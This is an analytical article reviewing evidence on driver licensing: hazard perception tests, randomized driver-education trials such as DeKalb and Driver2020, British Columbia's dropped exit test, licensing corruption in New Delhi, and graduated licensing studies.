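A hazard perception test measures how quickly a person spots developing dangers in filmed or simulated traffic. This skill is closer to what new drivers lack than knowledge of road signs or the ability to reverse around a corner, and testing it predicts crashes somewhat better. In New South Wales, people who failed the test at least twice were 1.83 times as likely to crash as those who passed the first time. SWOV also cites Australian research in which people who passed such a test had 25% fewer crashes than those who did not.

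That last comparison is possible only where people take the test after they have started driving alone. Queensland tested drivers in this order until June 2021, when it rewrote its hazard perception test and required people to pass it before driving alone. Newstead, Gao and Rampollard (2025), in *Review of Queensland's Learner Driver Program*, found that after the change, the odds of a crash fell in drivers' second six months of driving alone and in the first year of the next license stage. They found no clear fall in the first six months, when an earlier test should have helped most. The change also coincided with the COVID pandemic, which the researchers warn may have affected the result.

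Britain's hazard perception test uses moving images. New drivers' crash risk fell slightly after the test was introduced, but such a small fall after a national change is hard to attribute to one cause. Together, the British and Australian results make hazard perception the most promising skill to test, though the evidence is still limited.

### The experiment in Washington State

The National Academies report includes an experiment on hazard perception training. Researchers enrolled 1,512 learners, mostly aged 15 and 16, at seven driving-school locations in Washington State between July and September 2024. They assigned 800 to online training, in which students clicked on places in a traffic scene where a hazard might be hidden. The other 712 watched videos about vehicle maintenance. Before and after, both groups took an 18-question test on hazards at intersections, on curves and behind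 other vehicles.

Training raised the average score from 39% to 63%, while the control group went from 38% to 40%. Among the 210 students who had taken a third test by March 2025, the trained group still scored higher, 58% to 43%. Repeating the same questions cannot explain the gap, because the control group repeated them too. But the training covered the same three kinds of scene as the test, so some students may have improved more at the test than at spotting hazards in general. The test also had no time limit, and time pressure is much of what makes hazards hard to spot on the road.

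It is much less clear whether training made these teenagers drive more safely. A phone app recorded speeding, phone use, hard braking, hard cornering and hard acceleration over 2.2 million miles. The report's summary gives the main result as 17 fewer distraction events per 100 miles in the trained group, but this is the difference between the two groups' changes from their starting rates. The trained group started with 12 more events per 100 miles than the control group. Its rate then fell by about 2, while the control group's rose by about 16. Speeding fell by 2.4 events per 100 miles in the control group but by only 0.6 in the trained group. The other three measures showed no significant effect.

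According to the summary, participants were randomly assigned, yet 30% of the trained group was Asian, compared with 13% of the control group, and 46% reported a household income of at least $100,000, compared with 31%. Differences this large would almost never arise from randomly assigning 1,512 individuals. Perhaps the researchers assigned whole classes or schools. If so, the experiment has far fewer independent units than participants, and differences between those classes or schools could easily be mistaken for effects of the training.

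The researchers next used the app data to sort the drivers into four risk groups. The high-risk group, 6.5% of drivers, averaged 71 risky events per 100 miles, compared with 10 in the low-risk group. Drivers who scored 10 percentage points higher on the rear-end questions had nearly 20% lower odds of being in the high-risk group. This result was barely statistically significant, and scores on the questions about intersections and curves did not predict who was in that group. A second analysis, using all four groups, found stronger evidence for the rear-end questions but a smaller effect of 11%.

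The road test did worse. The researchers built a model to predict a driver's risk group from 122 items on the examiner's sheet. It correctly classified 94% of the 248 drivers used to build it, but only 36% of 64 other drivers. Ignoring the test and putting all 64 in the low-risk group would have been right for 25 of them, or 39%, so the model did slightly worse than that. The National Academies report uses a less informative comparison, the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four groups. Only two of the 64 drivers were in the high-risk group, which is too few to show whether a road test can identify the most dangerous drivers.

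Two of the 12 kinds of mistake the researchers checked were linked to higher risk: poor lane control and speed at intersections, and failing to parallel park or to park properly on a hill. Each additional unit on their scale for these mistakes was linked to about 30% higher odds of being in a higher-risk group. But among 12 kinds of mistake, chance alone would produce two or more such findings about one time in eight.

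These results are all based on risky driving as measured by an app, and the researchers had no crash data. Much of the driving was probably supervised, since the app data end in early March 2025 and only about a third of the participants had passed a road test by May. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how these teenagers will drive alone. The app also had to infer who was driving, and could record a teenager as the driver when they were a passenger.

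The National Academies report nevertheless recommends that states add a hazard perception test and a period of driving without instructions from the examiner. It also recommends giving more weight to lane control and parking, and dropping items that rarely distinguish one driver from another, such as following and passing. These changes are reasonable to try, but the experiment does not show that any of them would prevent crashes. The researchers call for follow-up studies using crash records.

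### What a weak test does to 1,000 applicants

A test that predicts crashes can still be poor at screening. According to the National Academies report, nearly a third of new teenage drivers crash in their first year. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a license and that 330 of them would crash within a year if they all drove. Suppose also that a test fails 30% of those 330 and 20% of the other 670.

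| | Would crash | Would not crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fail** | 99 | 134 | 233 |
| **Pass** | 231 | 536 | 767 |
| **Total** | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

*The failure rates are invented.*

The test fails 99 people who would have crashed and 134 who would not have, and it passes 231 who go on to crash. The share of license holders who crash falls only from 33% to 30%.

The test would stop 99 of the 330 future crashers, but refusing 233 applicants by lottery would stop about 77, simply because fewer people would be driving. Only the other 22 are due to the test's ability to distinguish future crashers from other applicants.

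One third may also be too high an estimate of the share of applicants who would crash. New Jersey, for example, has roughly 20 police-reported crashes per 100 drivers in the first year. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants would crash, the same test would screen out 60 of them, along with 160 people who would not have crashed. The ratio is far worse for rarer events. If one new driver in 10,000 would have a fatal crash within the year, the test would wrongly screen out about 6,700 people for each one it correctly screened out.

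Most of the 233 who fail would pass on a later attempt, as happened in Massachusetts in the 1930s, so failing would mainly delay them by some weeks or months.

### Retesting older drivers

Screening is easier to study among older people because they are already driving when they take the test. In May 1999, New Zealand introduced a new on-road test that drivers had to take every two years from the age of 80. Among those who took it in the first three years, each failed attempt was associated with 33% higher odds of an injury crash over the next two years (confidence interval 14% to 55%). The estimate accounts for age, sex, minor traffic violations and whether the person lived with another driver.

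This is better than most of the evidence on new drivers, and it suggests that a road test can identify some people whose driving has declined. However, it covers only people who eventually kept their license. It also does not show whether the testing reduced crashes overall, which depends on who stopped driving and how they got around afterward.

American states have tried many different renewal rules, so researchers can look for effects on deaths. Across 46 states between 1986 and 2011, requiring drivers to renew in person was associated with a 31% fall in the rate at which people aged 85 and over were drivers in fatal crashes, relative to drivers aged 40 to 54. Adding a vision test to in-person renewal brought no further reduction. Where people could renew by mail or online, requiring a vision test was associated with a 36% fall. Neither rule had a clear effect on drivers younger than 85.

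Road tests at renewal had no significant effect at any age, but only Illinois, Indiana and New Hampshire ever required them of older drivers, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. Written tests showed no benefit either. Having to renew in person did as much as any test. These rates are per person in the population, so part of the fall could come from people who gave up driving instead of going to the licensing office. Staff may also have noticed applicants who were plainly unfit to drive.

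People who stop driving still need to get around, and an older person is much more likely to die when struck on foot than in a collision between cars. When Finland required medical checks for older drivers and Sweden did not, older Finnish drivers did not have a lower crash rate than Swedish ones, and more older Finns died as pedestrians and cyclists. Denmark later added a cognitive test to license renewal at 70. Fatal crashes involving older drivers did not fall significantly, but deaths among older pedestrians and cyclists rose. Finland and Sweden differ in other ways, and the Danish result comes from a simple before-and-after comparison. Still, counting only drivers' crashes would miss any added deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which could cancel out the benefit of screening.

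### British Columbia drops its second road test

British Columbia used to require two road tests, one before a new driver could drive alone and another to leave the restricted stage. It abolished the second on 19 October 2026. *Changes to the Graduated Licensing Program*, from ICBC, the province's public car insurer and licensing agency, explains the new system. Drivers now need a clean record for 24 months, or 12 months if they are 25 or older. An approved course can reduce the 24 months to 18. Convictions for excessive speeding or using an electronic device count against that record, as do driving prohibitions and suspensions. For another 12 months, drivers who qualify may not drive with any alcohol or drugs in their system.

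ICBC's two main reasons are to align the province with other places and to make licenses easier to get in rural, remote and Indigenous communities, where taking a road test can mean a long journey. The government also argued that a driving record is a better guide to safety than a test. In October 2025 the public safety minister, Nina Krieger, told a committee of the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia that in a study from New South Wales, whether drivers had gone two years without an offense predicted crashes better than an exit test did. Krieger also cited a Traffic Injury Research Foundation framework under which a clean record can replace or supplement a second test.

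Tim Schewe, a road-safety advocate who has worked in traffic enforcement, looked at the same evidence in Fraser Valley News Network's *B.C. Replaces Second Road Test* (2026). He points out that the Australian exit test also predicted crashes, and that the test and the driving record together predicted them best. The foundation recommends an advanced test before a full license, although it admits that research on the benefits is limited. This evidence supports checking driving records but only weakly supports dropping the test. Drivers may also have clean records because they hardly drive or because the police have never seen them drive badly.

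By July 2026 Krieger was making a more modest claim, that experience predicts long-term safety "as reliably as a single road test" (Government of British Columbia, 2026). The government added that three of the four provinces with the lowest road-death rates have no exit test. But Global News reported that British Columbia's change would leave Ontario as the only province with one, so eight of the ten provinces already had none. If exit tests made no difference, one would expect about three of the four safest provinces not to have one.

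Krieger told the committee that there was no evidence that the second test improved safety, because so few places had one that nobody had evaluated it credibly. That leaves the question open, and British Columbia was unusually well placed to answer it, because people who failed the second test kept driving under their existing restrictions. Drivers there took the test about 64,000 times a year and passed 68% of the time, so there were about 20,000 failures a year. ICBC could have compared the later crashes of people who passed and people who failed, although it would have had to allow for the restrictions that ended when a driver passed. The evidence Krieger cited came from outside the province.

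Hon Chan, an opposition member, asked how the province would protect the public from the drivers who would have failed. Krieger replied that failing made no difference to safety, because those drivers drove straight home. Chan answered that they drove under limits on alcohol and passengers until they passed. Both points are fair, since drivers who failed the second test could still drive but stayed under the restrictions longer.

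The government plans an evaluation after about five years. It will be hard to interpret, because on the same day the province also shortened the learner and restricted stages for people aged 25 and over.

### Whether tests make people prepare

Defenders of driving tests can accept most of this evidence and still argue that tests prevent crashes by making people prepare. If every learner practiced checking mirrors because the test required it, and everyone then passed, comparing test-takers with one another would not reveal the benefit, because they would all share it.

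Haire and colleagues add that a harder test could help even if the extra practice taught people nothing, because they would start driving later. Global News reported one objection to British Columbia's change, that without a second test new drivers may practice too little or pick up bad habits before they get a full license.

The National Academies report calls today's licensing tests "largely symbolic events" and finds little sign that they influence how much or how well people practice. Connecticut lengthened its written test from 16 questions to 25 and raised the pass mark from 75% to 80%, but Haire and colleagues found no measurable change in how well prepared applicants were. The state also doubled its required practice from 20 hours to 40, but learners did not report significantly more practice, and more than half fell short of the 40 hours.

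These were small changes to easy requirements, however, and a test that people expected to fail without practice might affect them differently. One older American study offers some support for this. Teenagers who received a better driver's manual, and a written test based on it, had somewhat fewer crashes than those who used the standard versions. The Washington researchers similarly proposed a hazard perception test, which they hoped would give learners a reason to complete the training. To find out whether this works, researchers need to have similar learners prepare for different tests and then count their crashes, as in a British trial of a redesigned road test.

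## Randomized trials of driver training, tests and the issuing of licenses

Driving courses tend to attract people who would have been careful anyway. By the early 1960s some 30 American studies had credited driver education with reducing crashes, but many had only compared students who chose the course with students who did not (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum*, 2009). According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, critics later showed that the graduates were more often female, came from richer families and drove fewer miles.

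A randomized trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the training or takes the new test. With enough participants, the groups will be similar in income, caution and anything else that affects crashes, including traits nobody measured. A later difference in crashes is then due to the training or test, or to luck.

Crashes are rare, so it is hard to rule out luck as the explanation for a trial's result. The table shows roughly how many people a trial needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

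| Share of untrained drivers affected in a year | To detect a 20% fall | To detect a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 (any crash) | 1,400 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 50 (a more serious crash) | 17,000 | 73,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (a fatal crash) | 3.5 million | 15 million |

*People needed in each of two groups, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The crash rates are illustrative.*

A trial with a few thousand people can detect a moderate fall in total crashes, most of which are minor, but no realistic trial could show whether training prevents deaths.

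Participants also drop out, and the groups stay comparable only if the same kinds of people leave each one. Training can also lead people to get a license sooner, which gives them more time in which to crash. Counting crashes only among license holders hides this effect. It also means that the groups being compared are no longer randomly assigned, because people decide for themselves when to get a license.

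### The DeKalb County experiment

The largest trial took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Congress had made driver education a major part of federal road-safety policy in 1966, and NHTSA wanted a definitive test of whether it worked. Researchers identified more than 1,700 driving behaviors, asked experts to rate how much each mattered for safety, and built a course around the most important ones. Students received over 70 hours of instruction in classrooms and simulators, on a closed course and on the road, some of it at night. The standard American course had 30 hours in the classroom and six behind the wheel.

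The trial cost more than $4 million and enrolled 16,338 high-school students who wanted a license as soon as possible. Within each school, the researchers grouped students by sex, grades and family background, then randomly assigned them to three groups of about 5,400. One group took the long course. Another took a basic course of about 20 hours, plus one hour on the road, that taught little beyond what the license test required. The control group had no formal training.

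*School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001) reports that 87% of students assigned to either course got a license, compared with 84% of the control group. Over the next two to four years, 27.5% of the trained students and 26.7% of the control group crashed. The 95% confidence interval was from a 2% lower risk of crashing to a 9% higher one, so the two courses together could have had at most a very small overall benefit. The extra licenses could account for the extra crashes, because about 32 students crashed for every 100 with a license in both groups.

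Researchers have analyzed the DeKalb data at least five times and still disagree about the first months of driving. The analyses that counted every student in the group they were assigned to found either no effect or harm. One of these, a 1986 paper co-authored by Williams, found that students assigned to the long course were significantly more likely to crash and to get traffic tickets. But *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) cites a reanalysis that found 13.1% fewer crashes in the first six months after licensing, when new drivers are at most risk.

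That 13.1% applies to students who already had a license. Williams and colleagues object that such comparisons are not a valid test, because the trained students got licenses sooner and the licensed students in the control group drove more. The basic course also did at least as well as the long one, which is hard to explain if the instruction itself made students safer.

NHTSA notes evidence that the students' knowledge and skills improved, but says that nobody has established a link between these gains and safer driving in the long term. After the trial, many high schools dropped driver education, partly to save money, and federal funding for it fell.

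Walshe and colleagues argue that the result is out of date because DeKalb's students learned to drive before graduated licensing and cell phones. Under graduated licensing, a minimum learner period limits how much sooner a course can get students licensed, so the harm might be smaller today, though that would not show that the courses help.

### Training and earlier licenses

Roberts and Kwan, writing for Cochrane, an organization that reviews health research, found only two other trials that had randomly assigned young people to driver education or to none, both much smaller. In Australia, researchers assigned 779 young men to one of three courses or to no formal training. Up to three years after licensing, 42% of both the trained and untrained men had crashed. The confidence interval runs from a 17% lower risk to a 23% higher one, so this trial provides little evidence about moderate effects.

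The New Zealand trial assigned 848 students aged 15 to 18 either to an Automobile Association course or to learning however they liked. Young men who took the course got their license after 111 days on average, compared with 300 days for young men who did not. For young women the figures were 105 and 415 days. Within 18 months of enrolling, 16% of the trained group and 14.5% of the control group had crashed.

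The trained New Zealanders therefore had licenses for many more months than the other group, but only slightly more of them crashed. The course may have helped, or teenagers who got a license early may have had no car and hardly driven. Only 123 students crashed in the two groups combined, too few to tell which explanation is right.

Roberts and Kwan concluded that driver education leads to earlier licensing. They found no evidence that it reduced crashes and concluded that it might modestly increase them. They recommended that nobody offer such courses outside a randomized trial. This is a strong recommendation, given that the increase in crashes was not statistically significant in any of the three trials and that teenagers gain some mobility from an earlier license.

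Training requirements can also delay licensing. In 1993, Louisiana began requiring a 26-hour course for a license at 15, while 16-year-olds needed only six hours. The number of 15-year-olds with licenses fell by about a third. Crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11% to 20%, though crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose. This was not a randomized trial, but it suggests that a long, expensive course can prevent crashes simply by delaying licensing.

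Two other trials gave mixed results. A British study from 1973 randomly assigned students to several kinds of training or to none. Trained students had fewer crashes per person but no fewer per mile, so they apparently drove less. A Swedish trial compared learners taught only by their parents with learners who also had professional lessons. Those who had professional lessons crashed more in the first year and less in the second, with no overall difference between the groups.

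### A redesigned driving test in Britain

A new test might succeed where courses had failed if it gave learners a reason to practice more widely. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory tried such a test with about 4,300 learners, according to DVSA, the agency that runs British driving tests. The new test included a longer period of driving without turn-by-turn instructions from the examiner, and the use of satellite navigation.

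TRL recruited learners through their driving instructors and assigned them to the old or new practical driving test by a "pseudo-random" method (Helman, Wallbank and colleagues, 2018, *Transforming the practical driving test*). This is weaker than random assignment, but much better than letting learners or instructors choose. The learners answered a survey when they passed and another six months later.

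Learners preparing for the new test changed their practice only modestly, driving slightly more on country roads and dual carriageways. When they passed, they were more confident and more aware of their limitations. But they were no less likely to report a collision in the next six months, even when the researchers compared them with a separate national sample.

The new test was not noticeably harder to pass, so it gave learners little reason to practice more. The trial was also too small to detect a moderate benefit. About one in 11 of the roughly 2,500 people who passed reported a collision. If half of them had taken each test, the trial would have had a good chance of detecting a fall in collisions only if the fall was about a third or more. DVSA adopted the new test in December 2017.

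### Driver2020

In 2015 the British government promised £2 million for research into helping learners and new drivers, and presented voluntary programs and new technology as alternatives to graduated licensing. This led to Driver2020, in which TRL tested five programs on people aged 17 to 24. Helman and Weekley (2024) summarize the whole trial in *Driver2020*, and Weekley, Helman and colleagues (2024) report on the learners in more detail.

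The trial had separate arms for learners and new drivers, each with its own control group. TRL randomly chose which program, if any, to offer each person, and people could ignore the offer. This randomized encouragement design tests what would happen if the government offered a program to everyone, which depends on both how well the program works and how many people use it.

One group of learners was offered an app for logging practice, with a small discount on insurance. A second group was offered three online modules on hazard perception, and a third was offered a day-long class on the knowledge, skills and attitudes of safe driving, which moved online during the pandemic. In the other arm, one group of new drivers was offered web materials for agreeing limits on night driving and passengers with a parent or other mentor. Another group was offered a telematics app that monitored their driving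 and rewarded safe scores with small treats and entries in a prize draw.

| Program | Offered to | People analyzed | Reported differences among those who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice logbook | Learners | 916 | More practice with passengers |
| Hazard perception training | Learners | 769 | Fewer attempts to pass the theory test |
| Class | Learners | 682 | Less practice in the dark, more on dual carriageways |
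| Mentoring agreement | New drivers | 2,356 | More limits on passengers and night driving; less driving in the dark in months 4 to 6 |
| Telematics app | New drivers | 2,234 | A more careless driving style; less driving in the dark in months 7 to 12 |

*The control groups had 925 learners and 2,258 new drivers. Selected statistically significant differences, from Helman and Weekley.*

None of the five programs reduced the collisions that people reported in their first year of driving alone. Among learners, the groups had almost the same collision rate, and adjusting for mileage, age, sex and the pandemic did not change this.

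Uptake of the programs was low, ranging from 3% to 16% of the people offered one, even though logging a single practice session counted as using the logbook. Among learners, hazard perception training had the highest uptake. In interviews, participants said they valued programs that seemed useful for getting a license, for example by helping them pass the theory test, which in Britain includes a hazard perception test. Learners may therefore be more willing to train for skills that will be tested.

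If 16% of a group used a program that halved their crashes, crashes in the whole group would fall by only 8%. If about one in six new drivers crashes in the first year, as the earlier British trial suggests, this trial could reliably detect only falls of about 30% or more in the learner arm and 18% or more in the new-driver arm. People who kept answering surveys were probably keener than average, but even double the uptake would have reduced crashes by only 16%. The trial is therefore good evidence that offering these programs on a voluntary basis would achieve little, but it doesn't show that they are ineffective for the people who use them.

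Many participants also dropped out. Of 16,214 learners who signed up, only 3,292 provided complete survey records, partly because the pandemic closed test centers and many could not pass in time. In the other arm, 6,848 of 12,307 new drivers provided complete records. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but the people who remained in each group may have differed.

The differences in the table are weaker evidence because they compare people who chose to use a program with matched members of the control group. The researchers could match people on what they had measured but not on every difference in motivation. It is also unclear whether people who did the hazard perception training sped less often in their first three months. The text of both reports says they did, but the figures in the learner report show the opposite. The trained group scored 14.3 and the control group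 11.4 on a scale where 100 means speeding all the time.

The telematics result may also be misleading. Drivers who had received critical feedback from an app might remember it and describe their driving as more careless, even if they drove no worse.

### A demanding road assessment in Philadelphia

A trial in Philadelphia with 458 teenagers aged 16 or 17 had a more encouraging result. Claims Journal's *Teens Who Receive Challenging Road Tests May Be Less Prone to Crashes* describes the two methods the trial tested for improving the learner period. One was a web-based plan for parents and learners, with tutorials, a practice planner, and a tool for logging and rating each drive. The other was an hour-long road assessment near the end of the learner period, in a car with dual controls.

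The assessment was much harder than an ordinary license test. Accompanied by a specialist in driver rehabilitation, the teenagers drove on highways, city streets, residential roads and winding rural roads, and had to manage their speed and anticipate hidden hazards. The teenagers and their parents then received feedback.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, teenagers who took the assessment had a 53% lower risk of a police-reported crash (confidence interval 9% to 76%), so the effect could be small or very large. Without adjustment, the share who crashed was 5.4 percentage points lower (confidence interval 0.3 points higher to 10.7 points lower). The web-based plan improved the quality and variety of practice, but its estimated 20% reduction in crash risk was far from statistically significant.

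The trial does not establish that the assessment worked and the practice plan did not. The confidence interval for the plan runs from a 56% reduction to a 43% increase, which overlaps heavily with the interval for the assessment. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that chance could easily explain the difference between the two results. Part of the study also used an assignment method that was not fully random.

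Still, the result supports the idea that a demanding test can make people prepare. Teenagers assigned to the assessment practiced more during the learner period, and in a wider range of situations. They may also have benefited from the feedback, which is seldom as detailed in an ordinary test. A larger trial could compare an assessment announced in advance with an unannounced one.

### Skill, attitudes and exposure

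Training can clearly improve skill, as it did for students in the DeKalb trial and learners in the National Academies' hazard perception experiment. The trials have not shown that this improvement leads to fewer crashes. The DeKalb trial is strong evidence against a large overall benefit from conventional courses, but most of the other trials could have missed a 10% or even 20% reduction in crashes, which would be worthwhile if the training were cheap.

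There is even less evidence that changing attitudes prevents crashes. The redesigned British test gave new drivers more insight into their limitations but did not detectably change collisions, and few people took up the Driver2020 class. The evidence against training is stronger for people who already have a license. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*, by Ker, Roberts and colleagues, combined trials with close to 300,000 participants for some outcomes and ruled out even modest benefits with reasonable confidence. But those drivers had more experience than a 17-year-old beginner and may have had less to learn.

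Driver training has had its clearest effect on exposure to driving, because courses changed when people got a license, sometimes by many months. A trial that measures only skill will miss this effect.

Newer trials often count risky driving instead of crashes, because risky driving is common enough to measure in a small group. Walshe and colleagues are assigning about 1,000 Pennsylvania learners to six hours with a professional instructor, two hours of online hazard training or a control course on vehicle maintenance and seat belts, and expect to finish in December 2027. Their main measure of crash risk is hard braking per 100 miles in the first two months after licensing. *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors* describes a trial that counts risky events among teenagers with traffic violations. These measures make small effects easier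 to detect, but a driver can brake hard less often without becoming less likely to crash. *Promoting transportation safety in adolescence* describes another Pennsylvania trial, which will test an online program for parents and teenagers and count police-reported crashes.

### How applicants in New Delhi got licenses without learning to drive

All these trials assume that an examiner will fail someone who cannot drive. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in New Delhi that tested what happens when this assumption is false. Between October 2004 and April 2005, the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, followed 822 men who were trying to get their first car license.

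Officially, an applicant first needed a learner permit, which required a written test. After at least 30 days, he could take a road test for a permanent license. The official fees came to 450 rupees, or about $10.

The researchers randomly assigned the men to three groups. The bonus group was offered 2,000 rupees, more than a third of the average monthly salary among those with jobs, for getting a permanent license within 31 days of the learner permit. The lesson group was offered up to 15 free half-hour driving lessons. The comparison group was asked only to get a license and report back. Everyone received a smaller payment for taking part.

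An independent driving school then gave a surprise driving test to the men who came back with a license. Its examiners did not know which group each man was in. The test began with basic questions, such as which pedal was the brake or where the clutch was, and anyone who got one wrong failed without going on the road.

In the comparison group, 37% obtained a permanent license, although many of the rest had never tried or had lost touch with the researchers. The rate was 28 percentage points higher in the bonus group, whose members also got their licenses 18 days sooner. They had not hurried to learn to drive, since 77% of the license holders in the bonus group said that nobody had taught them, compared with 49% in the comparison group.

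On the surprise test, 69% of license holders in the bonus group failed the opening questions, as did 61% in the comparison group and 11% in the lesson group. The difference between the bonus and comparison groups was not statistically significant. But far more of the bonus group had licenses, so about 45% of all its members had a license but failed these questions, roughly double the comparison group's 23%.

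Driving lessons improved people's chances of getting a license much less than a bonus for getting one quickly did. In the working paper, the lesson group was only slightly more likely than the comparison group to get a license, and the difference could have been due to chance. *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, the version published in 2007, says in its abstract that both the bonus and lesson groups were more likely than the comparison group to get one. According to both versions, members of the bonus group could get a license without knowing how to drive.

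Most of the men hired an agent, a private go-between who guided applicants through the licensing office. About three-quarters of those who got a license used one. Only 12% of agents' clients took the official road test, compared with nearly all of those who never used an agent. License holders in the comparison group paid 1,127 rupees on average, two and a half times the official fees. The researchers found no direct bribes to officials, and concluded that the agents passed on part of their fee to them.

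About 35% of those who began by taking the official test failed it. The failure rate was the same in all three groups and at every level of performance on the surprise test, so good drivers were as likely to fail as bad ones. Bertrand and colleagues infer that officials failed people arbitrarily so that they would pay agents.

The researchers sent actors to ask agents for prices and find out what the agents could arrange. Agents told every actor who claimed to have no time to learn to drive that he could still get a license, at the same price as actors who did not mention driving ability. They were much more likely to turn away actors who lacked proof of age or address, and almost no agents could get around the 30-day wait. The researchers suggest that supervisors can check dates and documents afterward, but not whether someone knew how to drive on the day of the test.

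Corruption therefore weakened some parts of the license more than others. The minimum age and waiting period still limited when people could start driving legally, and a check of the paperwork alone would have found most of it in order. But the road test no longer screened out people who could not drive, and it gave applicants little reason to learn.

The experiment covered only men, in one city, two decades ago, and it did not measure crashes. Some men who bought a license may have learned to drive before using it, or may never have driven much.

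## Crash rates before and after graduated licensing

A legislature that adopts graduated licensing usually applies it to all new drivers of certain ages from a set date, so researchers rarely have a randomly chosen control group. To estimate the law's effect, they measure the change in crash rates among the drivers it covers and subtract the change in a comparison group, such as older drivers in the same state or teenagers in states without the law.

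In the Cochrane review *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) use one study's figures to show how a comparison group changes the estimated effect. Among 16-year-olds, annual crashes per 10,000 people fell by 34%, from 387 before the law to 256 a year after it. Over the same period, the rate among people aged 25 and over fell by 13%, from 238 to 207. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives an estimated effect of 21%. The authorities had also raised the damage threshold for reporting minor crashes from $500 to $1,000, which would have reduced the count at every age. Without a comparison group, that reduction would have looked like a benefit of the law.

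Subtracting percentages is a rough method. Dividing one group's change by the other's gives a fall of 24% instead of 21%. The difference is small here, but for fatal crashes the review lists an adjusted fall of as much as 110%, and a crash rate cannot fall by more than 100%. Presumably fatal crashes had risen steeply in that study's comparison group.

### What could bias the estimate

As with the early comparisons of states, the crash rates of teenagers and middle-aged drivers might have diverged even without the law, because teenagers' driving can fall for reasons that hardly affect older people. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2014) says that the recession of the late 2000s substantially reduced driving by young teenagers. A study that compared the two groups in those years could therefore overstate how many crashes the law prevented.

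Timing can also distort before-and-after comparisons. Teenagers often rushed to get a license just before a law took effect, so unusually few started driving just after it. This makes the first year's results look too good, so Russell and colleagues generally left out the year in which a law began. Legislatures may also act after an especially bad year, when crashes would probably have fallen even without a new law.

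The law can also affect the comparison group. If there are fewer teenagers on the road, they will crash into fewer adults, and subtracting the adults' improvement will make the law look less effective than it was. If some teenagers put off driving until 18 and crash then, using 18- to 24-year-olds for comparison will make the law look more effective than it was. Some studies in the review used that age group.

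Using teenagers in a neighboring state as the comparison group avoids some of these problems, because they are the same age and live through the same recession. But the two states may differ in their other laws, their policing or how they record crashes. Only six of the 34 studies in the review used both kinds of comparison group.

### The Cochrane review

The review covers 34 studies of 21 programs, 16 of them in the United States, along with two analyses of more than 40 states. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per person fell by a median of 15.5% (range 8% to 27%), and crashes that injured or killed someone fell by a median of 21% (range 2% to 46%). Each median comes from five studies, and all these figures are adjusted for a comparison group.

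The review's abstract reports a 15.5% fall in 16-year-olds' crashes in the first year, but its results section gives that figure for later years and reports a first-year median of 11%. Either way, a typical program seems to have prevented between a tenth and a fifth of these crashes. Reductions were smaller in studies that counted all teenagers, with a median of 5.5% in the first year and 9.5% later.

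Cochrane now lists the review with a 2022 citation, but the text dates from 2011 and the searches ended between May and September 2009. It therefore does not cover later laws or driving habits.

Most of the individual studies were weak. Five had no comparison group, 16 did not use statistical models to allow for other influences, and only 15 clearly covered at least three years before and after the law. Russell and colleagues did not combine the results into a single average because the programs and methods differed so much. Still, nearly all the results showed a reduction. Most of the studies that modeled longer trends also found one, though their estimates were generally toward the low end.

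Two later reviews did combine results, and both found the largest benefit at age 16. *Graduated driver licensing and motor vehicle crashes involving teenage drivers* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) estimated that crashes causing injury or death fell by 22% at age 16 and 6% at age 17. *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (Masten, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), a report for NHTSA that also included minor crashes, estimated reductions of 16% at age 16 and 11% at age 17.

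### Comparing the states over time

American states adopted graduated licensing at different times, mostly between 1996 and 2002, so researchers could compare states that had just changed their rules with states that had not. Dee, Grabowski and Morrisey (2005) did this for 48 states from 1992 to 2002 in *Graduated driver licensing and teen traffic fatalities*. They counted all road deaths among people aged 15 to 17, so their estimate includes teenagers who gave up driving and were killed as passengers or pedestrians instead.

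Their model predicts the number of deaths in a state in a given year as

*deaths = α × exp(βX + γG + ν)*

where *α* is the state's usual level and *ν* is a nationwide effect for that year. *X* stands for population, unemployment, speed limits and laws on seat belts and alcohol, and *β* for their effects. *G* is 1 if the state has graduated licensing and 0 if it does not, so *γ* measures the effect of the law. The preferred estimate of *γ* is −0.056, or about 5.6% fewer deaths. Its standard error is 0.026, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of less than 1% to a fall of about 10%.

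The researchers tested this result in several ways. They ran the same model on people aged 21 to 23 and 24 to 26, whom the laws should hardly have affected, and found changes of only about 1%, well within the range of chance. Teenage deaths showed no clear downward trend before the laws began, but they were lower in every period afterward. The benefit seemed to shrink after three years, though few states had had the law that long. When the researchers allowed for a separate long-term trend in each state, the estimated reduction rose to 9.8%.

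Stricter systems were also associated with larger reductions in deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rates a system "good" if it has a learner period of at least six months and, until age 17, either a night driving restriction starting by 10 p.m. or a limit of one teenage passenger. Dee and colleagues found 19% fewer deaths under good systems (closer to 17% when converted from the model's logarithmic scale), 5.9% fewer under "fair" systems and 4.6% fewer under "marginal" ones. The estimate for marginal systems was not statistically significant, and the estimate for good systems is based on very few cases, because they made up only 3% of the data.

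*Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt, Teoh and colleagues, 2010) used data up to 2007, when more states had strict laws. With drivers aged 30 to 59 as the comparison group, it found that the fatal crash rate of 15- to 17-year-olds was 30% lower under laws rated good, and 11% lower under laws rated fair, than under laws rated poor. NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) reports that three other national studies found reductions of 8% to 14% in fatal crashes at ages 16 and 17.

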